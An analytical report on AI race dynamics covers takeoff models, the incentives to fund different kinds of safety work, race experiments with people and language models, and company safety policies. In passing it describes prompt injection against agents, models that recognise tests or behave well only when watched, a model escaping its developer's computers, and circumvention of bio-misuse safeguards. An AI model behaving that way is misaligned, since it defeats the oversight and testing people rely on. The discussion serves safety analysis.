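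Capability research gets faster as models improve and companies install more chips. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the companies choose, so halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later model. The rate at which catastrophes occur (the hazard) is:

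hazard = (danger of the current model + danger of the next step × speed) × e^(−S)

More capable models are more dangerous to use, and training a new model is dangerous because nobody knows its properties yet. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard from any later model to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down allows more time for this research but also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model. With Gan's numbers, at the speeds racing companies choose, slowing down would reduce the hazard more through extra knowledge than it would add through longer exposure.

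A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. Companies that survive the takeoff compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5. The benchmark is a common rule that sets the same research share for every company to maximise their combined payoff. That payoff excludes harm to the rest of the world, so a rule that served the public could be stricter.

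Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a company accepted it. Under a rule that applied to all three companies, the reduction would have to be 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A company racing the other two would require 8.3 points. It ignores its rivals' losses, which triples the 0.25 to 0.75, and it would fall behind them by delaying, which adds 7.5.

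| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest means awarding the prize by lottery, so that speed no longer affects who wins. Removing the hazard externality means making each company count all the harm that its own research might do. (The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to a 3.1% research share.)

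In Gan's model, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with racing. The share of that gap attributed to the contest depends on which force one removes first. Gan also reports a version in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

| | Contest effect, at 75% risk | Hazard externality, at 75% risk | Contest effect, at 25% risk | Hazard externality, at 25% risk |
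|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 9% | 69% | 31% |
| Hazard externality removed first | 39% | 61% | 20% | 80% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 35% | 44% | 56% |

The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm is three times as willing to take risks for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize, so removing either force first removes much of the race. The average over both orders is the fairest summary, and it attributes more of the race to the contest when risk is high and more to the externality when risk is lower.

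These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose how decisive the contest was so that racing companies would use half their computing power for research. The 69 months is therefore a result of the model, but the 18-month race is an assumption. If the contest were half as decisive, racing would take about 29 months and carry a 49% risk. If takeoff took less than about 13 months, companies would not choose to use half their computing power for research, however decisive the contest was.

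The common rule is also extreme, since it nearly stops capability research at the start. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%. Gan's model includes American companies but no foreign rivals, so it can't show how much of the hurry comes from competition with China.

In Gan's main comparison, safety's share of spending stays at 5% throughout, so racing does not reduce it. A race could still make a country much less safe by leaving less time for safety research. At Gan's rate of learning, 18 months of safety research reduces the hazard from the final model to about 21% of its level without any research, while 69 months reduces it to about 0.3%.

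### Less time at each capability level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the argument about time without a formal model. If a race makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next replaces it. If nothing else changes, they make less progress on safety at each level of capability, so they know less when they reach the next.

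The argument is weakest in assuming that nothing else changes, because a race may also bring in money. The total safety effort at each level depends on safety spending divided by the speed of development. If both double, researchers do the same amount of work on each generation in half the time. In the earlier invented example, safety spending doubled while capability spending rose 4.2 times. If progress kept pace with capability spending, each generation would get slightly less than half as much safety work as before.

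The same amount of work may achieve less when researchers have to do it faster. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and some problems appear only after people have used a model for months. Gan's model includes diminishing returns of this kind. Doubling safety's share of computing power speeds up learning by only about 21%, so if the share doubled but the time available halved, researchers would learn about 40% less.

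Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, which helps only if someone can delay or withdraw a model that fails the test. A country determined to win may fund excellent tests and then ignore the results, much as the Shuttle's managers repeatedly waived their own launch constraint.

The best reply is that safety researchers need advanced models, because results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones and capable AI can do some of the research itself. Slowing down would then delay safety work too, and a common rule might help less than Gan's figures suggest, since Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. But racing brings forward both the useful model and its more dangerous successor. Researchers benefit only if they can do enough with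 the first model before the second arrives, and faster development gives them less time to do it unless the company pauses.

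## Which AI safety work a rival has reason to pay for

Countries and companies in an AI race have good reason to pay for safety work that makes their models more useful. They have much less reason to pay for preventing rare disasters, especially ones that would mostly hurt other people. The argument that racing lowers safety spending assumes that safety work slows development. Only some of it does, so a race's effect on safety spending depends on the kind of work.

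### Safety as a product feature

After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Developers correct this partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers from the model, many times over. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

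Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to develop RLHF in 2017 to train models in behaviour that people can recognise as good but can't define precisely. The method also proved commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that companies have refined RLHF extensively and that it remains central to frontier models. Commercial competition is enough to explain this investment, since customers want a model that does what they ask.

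Customers' approval is an imperfect guide to safety, though. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as other models on standard tests. A company that trains its model to please people could make it less safe without noticing.

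Trout gives hallucinations, false claims that language models present as fact, as another case where safety and quality overlap. A chatbot that invents a refund policy embarrasses the company using it, and banks hesitate to give unreliable models important work, so any developer that solved the problem would win customers. Trout infers that companies must be investing heavily in a solution. This is plausible, but the inference is based on incentives rather than spending data.

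The commercial case is at least as strong for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting agents. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. A business is unlikely to give an agent access to its email if a stranger can take control of the agent that way.

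Rivalry between states gives developers another reason to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A country that steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it. Protecting them preserves the developer's lead, so even a government that cares only about winning should want it. But protecting the weights doesn't make the model behave well.

### Military demand for dependable AI

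Armed forces want dependable AI for much the same reason that the US Air Force wanted dependable missiles. *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, covers interpretability, control and resistance to attack. University teams will do the research with access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power. The agenda draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies.

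Parts of the agenda are close to the core of alignment research. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. It also wants better sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for agents whose goals may differ from what their operators intend.

DARPA argues that industry has underfunded these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", though it has an interest in saying so about its own programme. Still, the programme is good evidence that rivalry between states can lead them to fund some safety work that competing companies neglect, because DARPA explicitly ties the programme to American dominance in AI. Another DARPA programme, CLARA, covers high-assurance AI that combines predictive systems with rule-based reasoning. Its possible uses include planning courses of action, medical decisions and supply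 chains, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

The Pentagon's leaders are also in a hurry. The administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War. In a January memo on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The department also asks AI suppliers to make their latest models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

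Commanders may still reject an AI that ignores orders, since the department also plans to judge systems by how much people use them and how much they help a mission. But a department that tracks deployment speed every month will notice a late model much sooner than a subtly misaligned one. Even if DARPA produces excellent methods for checking models, the armed forces may have too little time to use those methods.

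### Three questions about a failure

These examples suggest a rough test for whether a rival has its own reason to fund a kind of safety work. The test concerns the failure the work would prevent and the "buyer", meaning whoever pays for the AI, such as a business or an army.

1. Does the buyer see the failure?
2. Does the buyer bear the harm?
3. Does the failure appear before deployment at scale?

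Buyers can reward only the improvements they can detect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) observes that the first widely used AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose output people can check in seconds. Safety is often much harder to check. A developer can demonstrate a capability by showing the model succeed, but to demonstrate safety it has to show that a dangerous behaviour won't occur even when someone tries to cause it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that when a model scores 99.9% on a test, the 0.1% of cases it failed are more informative about safety than the score.

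A buyer who sees a failure may still not care if it harms someone else. Trout explains that customers will pay extra for a safer product when they think an unsafe one might injure them, so the market creates some of the incentive for safety that courts would otherwise have to provide. Bystanders can't add to that incentive by refusing to buy, because they aren't customers.

A failure found in testing can stop a sale, but one that appears after millions of people depend on a model may be too expensive to fix quickly. In a race between states, a government may also fear that withdrawing the model would let its rival take the lead.

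Duds on the missile range met all three criteria of this test, and the Air Force paid to prevent them. The table applies the test to six kinds of AI safety work. The ratings are judgements about a buyer's incentives, which are only one reason anyone funds safety research.

| Safety work | Does the buyer see the failure? | Does the buyer bear the harm? | Does it appear before deployment at scale? | Rival's reason to pay |
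|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Strong |
| Robustness to attack | Sometimes | Only if the buyer is the target | Often | Strong for attacks on the buyer, weak for attacks on others |
| Interpretability | Partly | Partly | Partly | Moderate |
| Detection of deception | Rarely | Partly | Unreliably | Weak, except for routine dishonesty |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Rarely | Companies rarely, governments often | Yes, if someone looks | Weak for companies, stronger for governments |
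| Alignment of systems more capable than their overseers | Rarely | Along with everyone else | Perhaps not | Weakest |

Robustness gets a split rating because some attacks harm the customer and others harm third parties. If a prompt injection makes an agent leak its owner's files, the owner will demand a fix. If a user tricks a model into helping with a biological weapon, the attacker is the customer and has no reason to demand one. Casper and Mindermann report that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. This is roughly what we would expect if customers' money mainly paid for protecting customers, although misuse may also just be harder to stop.

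Interpretability helps buyers find out why a system failed, so they have some reason to pay for it. But they may not be able to tell a correct explanation from a convincing one. DARPA warns that automated tools could produce fluent but unfaithful accounts of a model's behaviour and lead operators to trust the model too much. A buyer can test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do next, and DARPA wants methods that operators can check in this way. Without such tests, competition could reward explanations for being plausible, whether or not they are correct.

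Deception is harder still. An agent that falsely reports having finished a job will usually get caught, and its owner will complain, but a model that behaves well only during tests gives the buyer nothing to complain about. Casper and Mindermann say that some models have begun to recognise tests, which makes the results less trustworthy. Developers still have a selfish reason to work on this, because their product is harder to measure if it behaves differently under test.

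A business customer gains almost nothing from learning that a model could help someone make a pathogen. A government has more reason to find out, because it would have to deal with an attack on its population, and it may also want to know what a rival's models could do. Companies do some of this work without much customer demand. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Regulation, reputation and their staff's convictions might each have contributed, and the three questions cover none of these.

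A rival has the least reason to pay for work on aligning systems more capable than their overseers, since the overseers may not be able to tell good work from bad. Some of this work does have a funder. The second round of AI Forge includes research on controlling AI that does its own research and development, and on checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise, according to the list of topics published by GovSignals. A laboratory has reason to pay for such checks because it bears the loss if it spends a year on a wrong answer. It has much less reason to fund research on a system that gives correct answers for years and turns against its operators only once it can get away with it.

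### Tail risks

Trout draws on insurance law to ask where competition already makes companies careful and where insurers might have to. (Trout works for an AI insurer, which would benefit if insurers were needed.) Trout separates product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt outsiders. A coding agent crashing its user's systems is a product accident, while a model escaping from its developer's computers during testing and committing cybercrimes is a non-product accident.

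Trout expects fierce competition to bring considerable investment in safety against many types of accident, mostly the frequent ones that cost customers money or put them off using AI. Competition is much less effective against catastrophic tail risks, which are very harmful events with a low or very uncertain probability. A developer gets no reliable advantage from reducing such a risk, and any benefit may come long after the next funding round.

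The economics of research make this worse because exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and competitors can often copy the results. A developer therefore pays the full cost but keeps only part of the benefit. Public research grants, such as AI Forge, exist partly to solve this problem.

Fear of going out of business can make a company more or less careful. In a model Trout cites, a company threatened mainly by lawsuits takes more care than a fully solvent one would, while a company threatened mainly by poor profits takes less. Trout thinks most AI start-ups worry more about falling behind than about a catastrophic lawsuit. Governments can be in a similar position, as the Department of War's memo shows.

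The evidence that companies neglect tail risks is suggestive but not strong. Trout points to reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or running them after release. He also cites OpenAI's closure of its "superalignment" team, which had worked on controlling future superhuman AI, though the closure does not prove that all the team's work stopped. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question included biased AI among its examples of safety research. This is consistent with researchers considering catastrophic risks especially neglected, but the survey measured their opinions, not spending.

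Harms can be neglected for reasons other than rarity. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and such harms can be very common. AI-generated sexual images of real people already have many victims, but the victims are usually not the ones paying for the software.

Catalini and colleagues show how harm to others affects how much checking a company does. As an invented example, suppose an agent completes 10,000 jobs, 2% of them contain a hidden error that does $1,000 of damage, and checking a job costs $5. Checking everything costs $50,000 and prevents $200,000 of damage, so it is worthwhile overall. But a company that bears only a tenth of the damage would save just $20,000, so it won't check. It would have to bear a quarter of the damage to break even on checking.

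The same paper contains a much stronger claim about countries, which is that rivalry drives alignment down to the minimum viable level. It gives each country the following objective:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Here ψ measures rivalry, meaning how much a country minds its rival's strength. The paper assumes that alignment slows the growth of capability. Each country then does best by choosing as little alignment as it can, whatever the other does.

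This conclusion depends heavily on the formula leaving out safety, which means a country would choose the minimum even if ψ were zero and it had no rival to fear. Rivalry instead affects whether both countries would benefit from slowing down together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If each gives up one unit of capability, each loses 1 and gains ψ, so a joint slowdown benefits both only when ψ is greater than 1. Counting the danger of an accident would make a joint slowdown worthwhile at lower levels of rivalry.

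The claim also reverses if alignment speeds up capability, because the same two countries would then compete to have the best-aligned AI. That describes instruction-following fairly well but work on rare disasters poorly. The minimum viable level is also well above zero, because an army can't use a system that ignores its commands. Catalini and colleagues' result is therefore most convincing for the work near the bottom of the table, where more safety gives a country little advantage over its rival.

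### When useful safety work quickens the race

Safety work that also makes AI more useful can speed up the race. RLHF made language models safer in some ways, but it also helped turn them into a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and the revenue now pays for more powerful models. DARPA says on its *AI Forge* web page that it expects research on interpretability, control and robustness to accelerate the adoption of AI by industry and government.

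The effect could grow as AI takes over more AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capability, because developers can't make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. If so, solving just enough of the alignment problem to use such systems would remove one limit on development.

The usual view is that developers won't adopt safety methods that make their models much worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures a method's "safety tax" by how difficult it is to implement and how much it reduces a model's general capabilities. The paper proposes adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data to make the model better aligned. Developers could do this without new algorithms, and it seems to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

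This reply is right about adoption, but it doesn't show that the added safety outweighs the extra speed. Suppose a new method cuts the risk of disaster from each generation of models from 2% to 1%, and the resulting sales pay for two generations a year instead of one. The risk per year stays at about 2%, and researchers have half as long to study each generation. The method still lowers the yearly risk if it speeds up development by a smaller factor than it cuts the risk per generation.

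A safety method can also be cheap to adopt without making a model more capable, as alignment pretraining seems to be. Developers have little reason to refuse such methods, which also do little to speed up the race. Prompt-injection defences are a harder case, because businesses will give agents more to do once the defences work.

Casper and Mindermann recommend that competitors collaborate on safety research that gives nobody much of an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. Their contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, so there is some interest on both sides of the US–China rivalry. Because this research gives so little advantage, it is safe to share and unlikely to speed up the race, but no country or company can get ahead by paying for it.

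## How people and organisations treat safety when they fall behind

In a simple AI race game played for money, people take more risks after a rival does, and they may take more when they are behind. Structural biologists do lower-quality work on the projects where a race is most likely. Two leading AI companies have written safety policies that depend partly on what their competitors do. This evidence broadly agrees with the formal models of races, but none of it comes from states. It is also weaker on the effect of falling behind than on the tendency to copy a rival.

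### An AI race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people to play companies competing for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and 340 finished. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

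In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more. Two players who chose Safe earned 2p each, and two who chose Unsafe earned 4p each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 4.8p and the Safe player 1.2p. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won £2, or the two split it if they tied.

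Playing Unsafe brought a risk of a "setback", which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could have a setback. Its probability was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

These rules make a small lead very valuable. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe will tie and earn £1.18 each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright, with a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect to earn about £1.99. Polborn's model predicts reckless behaviour in contests like this, where a tiny advantage decides who wins.

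People often chose Unsafe, but they responded to the danger much less than theory suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but people in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, people chose it 64% of the time. A second prediction, that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, also failed.

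The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran because their predictions had failed. In that analysis, the rival's previous move mattered most. The estimates imply that a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both players chose Safe would have had about a 65% chance if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead.

Being a full step behind would have raised the same player's chance of choosing Unsafe to only about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out how each player began the race (p = 0.11). It also applies only after both players have chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, players who were behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

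The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to choose Unsafe. A player who lost the race could not suffer a setback, so someone far behind could collect the higher Unsafe payments at almost no risk. In a real AI race, a losing developer would still be exposed to a catastrophe that affected everyone.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment couldn't measure how much competition increased risk-taking. That would require a comparison group that developed the same technology without rivals. NASA also spent more money on safety during Apollo while keeping up its speed, an option the participants didn't have.

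### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the two-player race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. The table compares people with the five models for which they report results at each level of risk. It also includes the main version of a theoretical model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players copy the strategies that earn the most. (The figures for people leave out the first round.)

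| Share of choices that were Unsafe | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The theoretical model matched people's choices only roughly, and only after its designers added a lot of random behaviour. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closer than people did to the predicted switch, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

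People varied much more than any single language model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns of play, and the human players used all eleven. GPT-5 nano followed one of three cautious patterns 95% of the time. A language model can therefore match the average person's rate of Unsafe choices without playing like people do.

The models also behaved differently when behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When its instructions described a company executive who liked taking risks, the pattern reversed: it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. This may be because Unsafe choices had put it in the lead. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4 nano's choices.

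Instructions had a far larger effect than position. Moving from the most cautious description of the executive to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company or government let AI agents make decisions in a race, the agents' caution could depend heavily on whoever wrote their instructions.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues thoroughly tested this on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Most of the seven were also small, cheap models, so the results may not hold for stronger ones.

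### Races in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and they compete to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025) studied this competition in *Race to the Bottom*, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with quality scores for every structure scientists submit. Their main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

Hill and Stein counted a "priority race" when a second team had already submitted a structure of the same or a very similar protein by the time the first team's structure became public. This identifies only races that were nearly over, and a scientist's fear of a rival matters even if no rival exists. For their main comparisons, they therefore estimated each project's "potential", the number of citations it was likely to attract, from facts scientists would have known beforehand, such as the type of protein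 and the number of earlier papers about it.

Their measure of quality combines three standard scores:

- Resolution measures how much detail the X-ray data contain.
- R-free measures how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientists set aside while building it.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle.

Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 4 percentage points more likely to end in a race, compared with a base rate of about 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, when a typical project takes 22 months. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the gap between an average structure and one at the 25th percentile.

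Adjusting for the size and complexity of the protein reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the difficulty of studying important proteins probably explains little of it. A clear gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only 19% of these groups' structures appeared in journals, compared with 83% for other scientists. Quality fell less steeply in these groups as a protein's potential rose, as we would expect if competition causes much of the decline.

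Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several scientific fields, varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when competition seemed intense. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than the experiment with online volunteers that racing lowers quality, because they cover thousands of real projects that affected people's careers.

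Extra staff did not make up for the rush. Papers on the highest-potential structures had about 7.5 authors on average, compared with 6.5 for the lowest. Author count is a crude measure of effort, but it suggests that a race can attract more people to a project and still lower the quality of the result.

In structural biology, other scientists could see the quality scores, but this did not help enough because much of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, even if the work is visibly worse. The Minuteman programme, by contrast, improved reliability partly because its buyer could see failures and cared about them. Racing can lower quality even when the penalty for losing is not severe. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

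Poor protein structures can usually be fixed by repeating the work. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality this way, at a typical cost of $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. That is wasteful, but repeating the work could not undo a global catastrophe.

### Company safety policies that depend on competitors

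In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards dangerous models need. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

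Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The clause alone doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any safeguard. But if every developer adopted one like it, one careless company could give all the others permission to lower their standards. OpenAI's conditions would slow that process, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. In 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

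Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It had made that commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company gave up the commitment because of a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore acted because it feared falling behind in future, not because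 it had already lost the lead by pausing.

Anthropic's public statements were blunter. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that blaming competitive pressure was an oversimplification but did not "seem wrong". He also reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its word. A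 company has an obvious reason to blame its rivals for such a decision, so these explanations are better evidence that competition was an acceptable public justification than that it was decisive.

Anthropic has kept some safeguards without waiting for others to do the same. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections, mainly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and it later said that it had done so at reasonable cost. It also hoped that its safety policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first version. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, but it shows that a company may adopt a safeguard partly in the hope that rivals will copy it.

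Some commitments in the current policy become stricter when competitors are careful or far behind. The first two in the table cover only "highly capable" models, such as those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
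| All its leading competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their level of safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anthropic has no clear lead, and some competitors are careless | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row is a situation that Anthropic's list leaves out, and the one in which the formal models predict the most danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger, and Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows the same logic. The company also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations that the list does not cover, but competitors and the public can rely on that much less than on a promise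 to pause.

### How far this applies to states

Governments have much more at stake than a £2 prize. That could make them more reckless, if they think losing would threaten their survival, or more careful, because a disaster would hurt them too. The United States and the Soviet Union both paused crewed flights after their fatal accidents in 1967, which is some evidence that rivals can be careful.

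The experiment also gave players perfect information about a rival's latest choice, progress and accumulated risk, so they could respond to both caution and recklessness. States hide much of what they do with military technology. If a government can't tell whether its rival is being careful, it can't reward caution, and it may cut corners because it wrongly believes its rival is reckless. Structural biology is closer to this situation, since scientists often don't know who else is working on the same protein, but they still hurry.

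The experiment also differs from a race between states in time and money. A player who fell behind had minutes to respond and could catch up only by taking risks. A state has more time and can also spend more, as the United States did when it fell behind in space and Congress multiplied NASA's budget. Falling behind can therefore increase the money available for safety, which neither the experiment nor the structural biology study could capture. But a government that falls behind does not always pay for more testing. The Soviet Union skimped on ground tests of its N1 Moon rocket.

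The company policies come from the AI industry, but they mainly concern competition between companies. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer" and Anthropic's commitments refer to competitors, but neither distinguishes American companies from Chinese ones. A government could also force companies to keep a safeguard they would otherwise abandon.

Competition between countries may have affected Anthropic's decision indirectly, by making such regulation less likely. Anthropic did not mention China when it explained its policy change, but it complained that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". If the American government's belief that it must win an AI race has held back safety rules, it has also left each company with less assurance that its competitors will have to be careful too.

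## How AI money divides between safety and capability, and what drives it

Published safety research is growing much faster than AI research as a whole. At three leading machine learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Spending is harder to track because AI companies rarely publish figures like Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research computing power during one week in July 2026. Rivalry between the United States and China probably explains only a small part of the growth in papers or spending, though it has more influence on government policy.

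### Safety papers at three conferences

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety (meaning frontier systems and misalignment), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
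| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place in December. Safety's share has been similar at all three conferences, so adding NeurIPS should raise the number of papers a lot but the share only slightly, if at all.

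The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, because the conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers and safety's share of them rose 25-fold. The number of other papers quadrupled, from 2,692 to 10,980, so safety research did not grow by displacing the rest of the field.

Some of the 91.7% of papers not counted as safety research dealt with truthfulness, reliability or fairness rather than capabilities. A broader definition of safety would include many of these and raise the share above 8.3%. The boundary between safety and other research is also unclear, and a classifier that uses only abstracts depends on how researchers describe their work. If they have become more likely to call a paper "alignment" since 2019, some of the growth comes from that change in labeling.

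A narrower definition gives a much lower share. The language model also sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 subjects. Nearly three-quarters of them fell into the four largest:

- 657 were about interpretability.
- 457 were about alignment training.
- 298 were about adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to cause errors.
- 286 were about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

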